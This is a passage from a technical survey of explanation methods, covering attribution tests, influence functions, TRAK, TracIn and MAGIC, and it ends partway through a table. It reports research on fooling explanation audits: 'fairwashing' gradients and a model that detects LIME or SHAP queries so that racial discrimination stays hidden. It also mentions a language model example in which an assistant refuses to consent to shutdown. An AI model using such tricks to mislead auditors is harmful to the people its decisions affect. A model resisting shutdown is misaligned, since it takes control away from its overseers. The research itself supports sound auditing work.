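Retraining a large language model for every method and every level of deletion is impractical. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) instead compares each explanation with random choices of the same number of words. In its example, a model scores a film review 0.78 for positive sentiment, 0.72 when only the words the explanation marked, "gorgeous" and "seductive", remain, and 0.50 for an empty text. The two words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 that the full review adds to the empty-text score, or 79%. They do better than 46 of 50 random choices, a win rate of 92%. The win rate falls to 68% when words from other reviews replace the deleted ones to keep the text the same length.

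The test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and used attention weights and gradients as scores. With deletion, the explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. The results also depended heavily on how the text was edited. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention weights of a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% when the gaps were filled. A Qwen model scored about 77% both ways on the same task, and that agreement is better evidence than either result alone. On long film reviews, filling the gaps usually gave higher win rates than deletion. Win rates showed no detectable correlation with how well the scores matched the words that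 people marked as reasons.

Comparing an explanation with random deletions often changes the result. In 120 further tests, Basu and Chakraborty deleted steps from the written reasoning of larger models. An explanation passed the usual test if its comprehensiveness was at least 0.5, and passed theirs if its win rate was at least 55%. The two tests disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the explanation passed only the usual test. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on one question-answering dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.95, but about four in five random deletions did at least as much damage.

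Deletion tests can also understate the importance of input sentences when a model writes its answer freely. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that a model can produce plausible text from memory after the supposedly important sentences are removed.

Researchers can also test feature scores by intervening inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features and compared the scores with the effects of steering the model along each feature. In the linear version of the experiment, scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and about −0.05 with its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. The SHAP and integrated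 gradients scores were far from a close match to the steering effects, but the experiment tested internal features, so it doesn't settle how well the same methods score words.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends at all on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working towards the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. The randomised network no longer recognises anything, so if its heatmap looks the same as before, the heatmap can't have been explaining what the trained network had learned.

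The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps differed between the two networks, but guided backpropagation still put positive scores across most of a handwritten digit.

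In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. Someone who judged these maps by eye could easily accept a map from a network that had learned nothing useful.

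Passing this test is weak evidence that a method's scores match what the model uses. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, since new weights would give a new pattern. Failing is more informative, but the result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which decided the label. On these pictures, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the deciding object and passed the test. In a photograph with one main object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

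### Planting a known cue

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combined retraining with a dataset whose informative pixels they knew. They wanted to test a common assumption, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. ROAR only shows what happens to the top-ranked pixels, so they compared both ends of the ranking. Their measure, DiffROAR, uses two newly trained networks. One sees only the *k*% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image and the other only the *k*% with the smallest:

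$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

A positive DiffROAR supports the assumption, a random ranking gives 0 on average, and a negative value means the pixels with small gradients are more useful than those with large ones. Shah and colleagues repeated each measurement five times on four image datasets. DiffROAR was positive for a simple network that read house numbers and about 0 for one that classified pictures of clothing. It was negative for the larger networks, trained on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, whenever *k* was below about 40.

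In a repeat of the experiment, adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to make them fail, had positive DiffROAR scores on all four datasets. Training against larger alterations raised the scores further. When only 10% of the pixels remained, adversarially trained networks scored about 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard one on the house numbers. With three other network designs and 20% of the pixels, the standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and the adversarially trained ones about 15.

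Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR, like ROAR, has the weakness of assuming that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset for testing explanations without retraining. Each image consists of two square blocks stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, always holds the same pattern of lines. Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the null block almost never changed the predicted class. A correct explanation should therefore give the digit the high scores.

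The gradient highlighted both the digit and the null block in the standard networks, but only the digit in the adversarially trained ones. Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' gradients were marking places where a digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit.

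Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are 0. The network has one very wide hidden layer, and if training converges, it gives a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. One such classifier has a gradient of the same size at all five possible positions and 0 at the other five, so you can't tell from the gradient which position holds the label in a given input. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units had the same problem, but the gradients of adversarially trained ones did indicate the right position.

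The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because changing any of the five would change the score, but it doesn't show which number decided this case. Gradient × input would give the whole score to the right position, since the other numbers are 0. This doesn't work on BlockMNIST, where the null block is not empty. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the null block there too.

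Shah and colleagues' results make a good case against using a standard network's gradient to identify the evidence behind its predictions. The results don't show that every network leaks to the same degree, or explain how adversarial training suppresses the leakage. Adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on ordinary images. Their clearer heatmaps can't explain the standard network's predictions, because they describe a different network.

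The features a model uses aren't always the ones that carry information about the label. Suppose a sensor reading $x_1$ is the label plus noise, and a second reading $x_2$ is the noise alone. The best model computes $x_1-x_2$, although $x_2$ alone is unrelated to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such variables suppressors and criticises the gradient, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients for giving them nonzero scores. This is a flaw if the scores are meant to identify features related to the label. But $x_2$ should get a nonzero score if the scores are meant to show what the model uses, and a benchmark that penalises this doesn't test whether they do. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) avoids the issue by using text in which neither the words nor their positions carry any signal about the class, so a method that consistently favours some of them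 is biased.

### Same predictions, different explanations

A model's behaviour on real data doesn't determine its gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank whose loan model gives a weight of 0.9 to gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 to income. The gradient consists of these two weights, so it reveals the discrimination.

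Now the bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is 0, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the model's score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible. Gradient × input also makes gender look negligible unless the reader adds the scores for income and taxes. For an income of 1, those scores are 400.1 and −400, which sum to 0.1.

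Images offer far more room for this. The photographs a network is given make up a small fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. Training determines how the network's output changes between realistic images, but hardly constrains how it changes in directions that lead away from them. Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space. They prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target heatmap, another classifier exists that gives exactly the same outputs on the surface and whose gradient matches the target to within a mean squared error of $d/D$. This bound applies once the feature scores have been scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If images with 784 pixels varied in only 15 independent ways, it would be about 0.02. The theorem also covers gradient × input and the ε-rule of relevance propagation.

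The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, so Anders and colleagues trained some. They adjusted image networks to keep their outputs but produce the number 42 in every heatmap. On test images, the heatmaps closely matched the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading heatmaps for three methods: gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

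The altered network's heatmap correctly shows how the network responds away from realistic images, but one can't infer from it how the network decides real cases. Unaltered networks have a milder form of this problem because training leaves many directions unconstrained, and Anders and colleagues think the gradient in those directions is essentially random. To correct the heatmaps, they keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. This gave the original and altered networks similar heatmaps, and an attacker who trained against the corrected maps had much less success. Estimating the surface takes a lot of computation, though. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

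LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies of an input, so a model that treats those copies differently can make their explanations misleading without any manipulation of gradients. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a scaffolded model that first estimates whether an input is real or an altered copy. It can then use race to make decisions about real people, for example, but apply a harmless rule to the copies, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. The attack depends on recognising the copies, which should be harder if missing features are filled in with more realistic values.

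### What scores cannot reveal

Even when the developer is honest, a feature's score may give no information about what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

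Suppose two models, A and B, each take a single feature $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at $x=1$ and continuing to fall. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires $x$ to score 1 in both. But raising $x$ above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. If $x$ is a loan applicant's savings, the applicant can't tell from the score whether saving more would help.

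The general theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the family behaves that way and receives that score. A user might apply a rule to the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. If the rule is right with probability at least 0.9 for every model of one kind, it is right with probability at most 0.1 for some model of the other, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin.

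The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole family of models, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for any particular trained network. It also doesn't make the scores wrong as measures of contribution, since a score of 1 correctly describes how far the outputs of A and B changed from the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, but for larger changes it can fail too.

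Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem goes beyond the worst case. For a very simple family of models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that under their choice of baseline the score and the slope have different signs more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests varied single pixels, which is a harsh test for heatmaps that people read by region.

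*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem appears even in very simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. For instance, users can test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an X-ray classifier by changing those pixels many times and observing the output. They calculate that, if the output can't change faster than the input, roughly 20,000 queries would detect a 1% effect from a 5% change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

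## How methods choose the training examples they cite

A user can test a feature by changing it and querying the model again, but measuring a single leave-one-out effect takes a whole training run. If a network takes ten minutes to train on 50,000 images, measuring the effect of every image takes 347 days. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls the full measurement infeasible for large language models. Randomness requires even more computation, because training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of one image in 50,000.

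The datamodels method retrains the model on many random subsets of the training set, then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which examples were present. It uses the same training runs to estimate every example's effect. LIME fits a similar formula, but to predict the output from which parts of an input are present. According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), datamodels may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Most other methods estimate the effects from one or a few trained models.

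### Deriving the influence function

Removing an example is a large, all-or-nothing change. Koh and Liang's method instead changes the example's weight in the training loss by a tiny amount and works out how the trained model would respond. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the network's weights are $\theta$, and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

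$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\varepsilon$ must also be zero. At $\varepsilon=0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,$$

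where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the movement of the weights gives $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The chain rule then turns that movement into a change in the loss on a test example, meaning the input whose prediction needs explaining:

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

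Each training example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal I/n$. With this sign convention, an example is helpful if $\mathcal I$ is negative and harmful if it is positive, though many papers reverse the sign. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) found that the most helpful training images for a photograph of a samosa were other samosas, while the harmful ones included gyoza and apple pie.

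The training gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ describes how strongly the example affects the weights, and in which direction. If the model already fits an example well, its gradient is close to zero. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the size of the gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.4 therefore has a gradient 60 times as large as a similar one whose correct label gets 0.99. This is why outliers and mislabelled examples can dominate the scores.

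The inverse Hessian determines how far a given pull moves the weights. Suppose the average loss has a second derivative of 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another. A pull of size 1 moves the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 10, because moving the second weight raises the average loss much less. Finally, the test gradient converts the movement of the weights into a change in the test loss. If the weights move in a direction that doesn't affect the test loss, the influence is zero.

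Koh and Liang showed that leaving out the Hessian can make harmful training examples look helpful. They used logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training 7s were drawn so differently from the test 7 that including them made the model less confident in the correct label. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images isn't either.

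### An example with three numbers

The formula can be checked on a model with one weight. Let the training data be 1, 2 and 6, and let the loss on a number $x$ be half its squared distance from the estimate, $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best estimate is the mean, 3. At this estimate, the gradient of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the second derivative of the average loss is 1, so the influence of 6 on the estimate is 3. Multiplying by −1/3 gives the predicted effect of removing 6, a change of −1. This would move the estimate from 3 to 2, whereas retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

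The gap arises because the formula uses the Hessian of the full training set. Removing 6 leaves two numbers instead of three to constrain the estimate, so it moves further than the formula predicts. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects this by computing the Hessian without the removed example. When losses are summed rather than averaged, the plain method divides the gradient of −3 by 3. The rescaled method divides it by 2, which gives a change of −1.5 and the exact new estimate, 1.5.

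The correction eliminates the prediction error when one training example is removed, but not when several are. To predict the effect of removing a group, Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the corrected effects of its members. This is fast because it avoids recomputing the Hessian for every possible group, but each member's correction assumes that the others are still present. A full Newton step uses the Hessian of the loss on the examples left after the whole group is removed, and it is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

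| Numbers removed | Influence function | Rescaled influence function | Newton step for the group | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 6 | 2.33 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one number out of three is an extreme case. In a model with few weights and 50,000 training examples, removing one example hardly changes the Hessian, so the two methods give nearly the same results. The difference matters more when the number of weights is close to or above the number of training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression over fixed embeddings, where it takes little compute, so their experiments don't show how well it works for a whole deep network.

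Using the estimate to predict a test loss adds another error. For a test value of 2, the loss at the original estimate of 3 is 0.5. The influence function predicts that removing 6 will lower this loss by 1, to −0.5, although a squared loss can't be negative. Retraining without 6 gives a loss of 0.125.

### Fitting the formula to large networks

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using a procedure called LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian times the test gradient by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. With a second derivative of 0.5 and a test gradient of 1, for example, the exact result is 1/0.5 = 2. LiSSA starts at 1, then repeatedly halves the current value and adds 1, which gives 1.5,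 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. It often needs thousands of steps, but it runs once for each prediction, and the result can then be multiplied by the gradient of every training example.

A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached a unique minimum. Developers usually stop sooner, and a large network can have many weight settings that fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or it may have negative second derivatives in some directions, where the formula moves the weights the wrong way. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, a version with no negative second derivatives, and add a positive constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. In the three-number example, a damping constant of 1 halves the predicted movement, so the estimate after removing 6 becomes 2.5, even further from 1.5.

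Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the damped formula estimates how the final weights would shift to fit one example better or worse while staying close to their current values and keeping the other outputs similar. This small adjustment to the finished model differs from retraining without the example, and Grosse and colleagues expect the estimate to miss large reorganisations that happen inside a network during training.

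Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which makes the inverse practical to compute for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. "Curvature" here means the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. EK-FAC treats each layer as independent of the others and, within a layer, treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. Under these assumptions, two matrices with a million entries each can approximate it. The eigenvalue correction then measures how much the gradients vary along each direction given by these matrices, which reduces the error the assumptions introduce. They applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, not to attention.

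"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" includes an example in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. There are two reasons to be cautious about this second result, although it looks like a much better explanation. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the influence scores were computed for a model before fine-tuning. The search also covered only a fraction of the training text, and for some searches the researchers first filtered passages by the words they shared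 with the query, so passages with different wording were never scored.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, avoids the full Hessian by replacing the network with a simpler model. Close to the final weights, the network's output is roughly a linear function of the weights, so each training example can be described by the gradient of its output. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose input features are those gradients, and statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since 1981. The gradients are still too long to store. For a network with 10 million weights and 50,000 training examples, they contain 500 billion numbers. TRAK multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it to perhaps 1,000 numbers and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Write $\phi$ for the shortened gradient of the input, $\phi_i$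 for that of training example $i$, $\Phi$ for the matrix of all the $\phi_i$, and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives to example $i$'s correct label. The score, in the notation of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), is then essentially

$$\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The original formula has a denominator that serves the same purpose as Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaling, but Park and colleagues found that dropping it made little difference. They average the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness.

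Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed each of these steps and proved that the leave-one-out formula adds little error, but that the linear approximation and the random projection can each add enough to change the exact ranking of training examples. TRAK still separates strong influences from weak ones. If a user asks for three citations, the cited examples probably matter but may not be the three most influential. This conclusion is less certain for deep networks, because the main theorems cover models with fewer weights than training examples. The theorems also compare two extremes, an input that is itself the training example and an input unrelated to it.

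### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, whereas TracIn adds up each example's effect during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step on one example $z$, which moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, this lowers the loss on a test example by $\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$. The score of $z$ is the sum of these products over every step that used it. If the scores used the exact change in loss at each step, they would add up, over all the examples, to the total fall in the test loss during training. This is the same idea as completeness in integrated gradients, with the training run as the path.

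Suppose a program estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6 by starting at 0 and moving halfway towards each number in turn. In the order 1, 2, 6, the estimate goes to 0.5, 1.25 and 3.625. In the order 6, 2, 1, it goes to 3, 2.5 and 1.75. The idealised scores for a test value of 3 are very different in the two runs:

| Training number | Score in the order 1, 2, 6 | Score in the order 6, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
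| 1 | 1.38 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 1.59 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 4.50 |
| Total fall in the test loss | 4.30 | 3.72 |

Both columns are accurate accounts of what happened, but neither gives the effect of leaving a number out.

Storing the weights after every step is impractical, and real training uses batches of many examples at once. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the idealised version's one-example batches unrealistic. The practical version uses a few saved checkpoints and sums the gradient products over them:

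$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{i})\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{i}).$$

TracIn needs no Hessian and no assumption that training has converged, and it ignores the order of the examples. However, its results depend on which checkpoints the user picks, and using only a few can make the estimate less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to find mislabelled photographs, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. Checkpoints from the end of training add little because the gradients there are tiny. Garima and colleagues also removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists, because those examples have such large gradients that they scored highly, for or against, on many unrelated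 predictions.

TracIn handles duplicates better than leave-one-out because it credits every copy for the steps in which that copy lowered the loss. Its main omission is how later steps change an example's effect. When an estimate is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 in that order, TracIn scores 1 slightly higher than 6, even though the two later steps each halve the effect of 1 on the estimate.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) accounts for those later steps by treating the whole training run as one function that takes a weight for each training example and returns the final model's output. It computes the gradient of that function by applying the chain rule backwards through every training step. It also fixes the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so the result describes one particular model rather than the average outcome of many runs.

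In the run above, the derivatives of the final estimate are 0.125 for the number 1, 0.375 for 2 and 2.375 for 6. They correctly predict that skipping 6 lowers the estimate from 3.625 to 1.25, but they predict 3.125 for skipping both 1 and 2, which actually gives 3. MAGIC's influence is "exact" as a derivative, but using it to predict the effect of removing several examples is still a linear approximation.

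The approximation works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures aren't smooth, though developers can often modify them to be. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. When the conditions hold, MAGIC matches the results of retraining far more closely than the methods that use less compute.

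MAGIC also needs the training run, or the means to reproduce it. The developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), so outsiders can use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they do themselves. The same paper, *Bergson*, describes a software library for these methods. The library's version of MAGIC can work backwards through a run of 10,000 steps with on the order of 100 saved states. The library also includes SOURCE, a compromise that divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each.

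MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every prediction, so explaining 100 predictions takes 100 passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (September 2026) reduced this number in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Differentiation is linear, so one pass on the sum of two test losses returns the sum of their two sets of influence scores. Chen and colleagues run perhaps 10 passes on well-chosen combinations of the 100 losses, then approximate each prediction's scores from the 10 results, using information from an extra forward pass each time. One of their algorithms, MAGE, chooses combinations that best recover the scores overall, which favours predictions with large influences. The other, SPELL, gives every prediction equal importance. Any part of a prediction's influence that the combinations don't capture is lost, so the scores are less accurate for unusual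 predictions.

### Citing similar examples

Representer points combine influence with similarity. The last layer of a classifier multiplies an input's embedding by a matrix of weights to get the class scores. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of that matrix to the training loss. At a point where the gradient is zero, the pull of the training examples exactly balances the penalty, so the matrix must be a weighted sum of the training embeddings. The score of class $c$ for an input with embedding $f$ then splits into one term per training example:

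$$\text{score}_c=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{i,c}\;f_i\cdot f,\qquad \alpha_{i,c}=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\,\text{score}_c}.$$

The dot product $f_i\cdot f$ measures how similar the two embeddings are, and $\alpha_{i,c}$ measures how strongly example $i$ still influences the score of class $c$. Negative terms can also be informative. When a network mistook an antelope for a deer, Yeh and colleagues examined the training images with the most negative terms for "antelope". Many showed an antelope with another animal and were labeled as the other animal.

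The terms add up exactly to the score, but they don't predict how the score would change without a given example. For example, the number 6 contributes 2 to the mean of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3, but removing it lowers the mean by only 1.5, because the other two numbers then count for more. The method also depends only on the last layer's embeddings, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, so it leaves out the examples' effect on earlier layers. Most networks need extra training of the last layer before the theorem applies, and Garima and colleagues object that the explanation may then be unfaithful to the original network. Yeh and colleagues train the new layer to copy the original outputs, and on one set of photographs the two networks' outputs were almost perfectly correlated.

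Nearest-neighbour search uses only the similarity and ignores the pull. It computes the embedding of the input and of every training example, then cites the examples whose embeddings are closest to the input's. This is fast and needs no gradients, labels or record of training. In the flower network example, the test photograph gets a probability of 0.88 for "sunflower". Two training sunflowers each have an embedding whose dot product with the photograph's is 10, so nearest-neighbour search ranks them equally. But the network gives one a probability of 0.99 for its correct label and the other 0.6. The product of last-layer gradients, which TracIn uses, is therefore 0.024 for the first and 0.96 for the second, 40 times as much.

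A small distance between embeddings shows that the network represents two inputs similarly, but not that one caused the prediction for the other. If someone adds a new photograph to the collection, a search for the nearest embeddings can cite it even though the network never trained on it. An influence function can also score a new photograph, but its score estimates the effect of adding that photograph to the training set.

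Influential examples can also look like poor matches. Estate agents price a house by comparing it with similar houses that sold recently. Garima and colleagues used TracIn to find such comparisons for a model's price predictions in Palo Alto, an expensive Californian city, and the influential houses included some in Los Angeles and one on the island of Santa Catalina. A search for similar houses might well look more sensible to a buyer, but it would give the wrong list to someone asking which examples influenced the model's predictions.

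Similarity can still be a useful guide to influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple keyword matching beats gradient-based methods on some language model benchmarks and loses on others. These results are specific to the datasets tested, and a user can't know in advance whether they apply to a given prediction.

Some networks use similarity to training examples to make their predictions. The Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classifier predicts from the labels of the training examples nearest to the input at each layer. Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet compare parts of images. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of embeddings, one for each region. The network stores prototypes, often ten per class, as vectors of the same length as these embeddings. It measures how similar each prototype is to every region, keeps the highest score for each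 prototype, and adds up these scores using learned weights to get the class scores. During training, the algorithm periodically replaces each prototype with the closest embedding from a training image of the same class. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a patch of a training image, which the network can display next to the matching region of the input.

Suppose a photograph matches a petal prototype with a similarity of 4 and a seed-head prototype with a similarity of 2. If both prototypes have a weight of 1 for "sunflower", they contribute 6 to the sunflower score. This is a built-in explanation because the network computes its score from those similarities, whereas an ordinary classifier doesn't use the neighbours that a search finds afterwards. But the embeddings of two patches may be close because of a colour or texture that a person looking at the petals wouldn't notice. The displayed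 patch is also weak evidence of which training examples mattered, because all the training images helped to shape the layers that produce the embeddings. If a developer deleted the photograph behind the petal prototype and retrained the network, another sunflower photograph could supply a nearly identical prototype.

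## Whether the cited training examples shaped the prediction

Researchers can test a cited training example more directly than they can test a feature score, by retraining the model without the example and measuring how much the prediction changes (the leave-one-out effect). Much of the work on such tests goes into separating that effect from random variation between training runs.

### Tests that retrain the network

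The oldest test is correlation with leave-one-out retraining. A researcher scores each training example by how much its removal should change one prediction, retrains the network perhaps 40 times with a different example missing each time, and correlates the scores with the measured changes. This test misses the influence of duplicates, as the leave-one-out effect itself does, and the effects can be too small to measure reliably. For reinforcement learning, *RL-IF* (2026) describes the signal from a single example as extremely low. It therefore adds a test that removes 4,096 records at a time and averages 32 training runs for each of 100 such removals, or 3,200 runs in all.

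Removing many examples at once is also the idea behind the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced to evaluate TRAK. The researcher draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, trains networks on each, and checks whether the attribution scores predict which subsets give the highest outputs. *FrED* (2026), a paper on estimating the influence of external data, writes the prediction for a subset as the sum of the scores of its members:

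$$g(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i,\qquad \mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big[g(S_1),\dots,g(S_M)\big],\ \big[\bar f(S_1),\dots,\bar f(S_M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the score of training example $i$, $\bar f(S)$ is the output for the test input, averaged over several networks trained on $S$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Researchers usually average the result over many test inputs.

Suppose four training photographs, A, B, C and D, have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and A and B are nearly identical. There are six ways to choose two of them to train on.

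| Trained on | Sum of scores | Measured output | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C | 7 | 2.9 | 2 | 1 |
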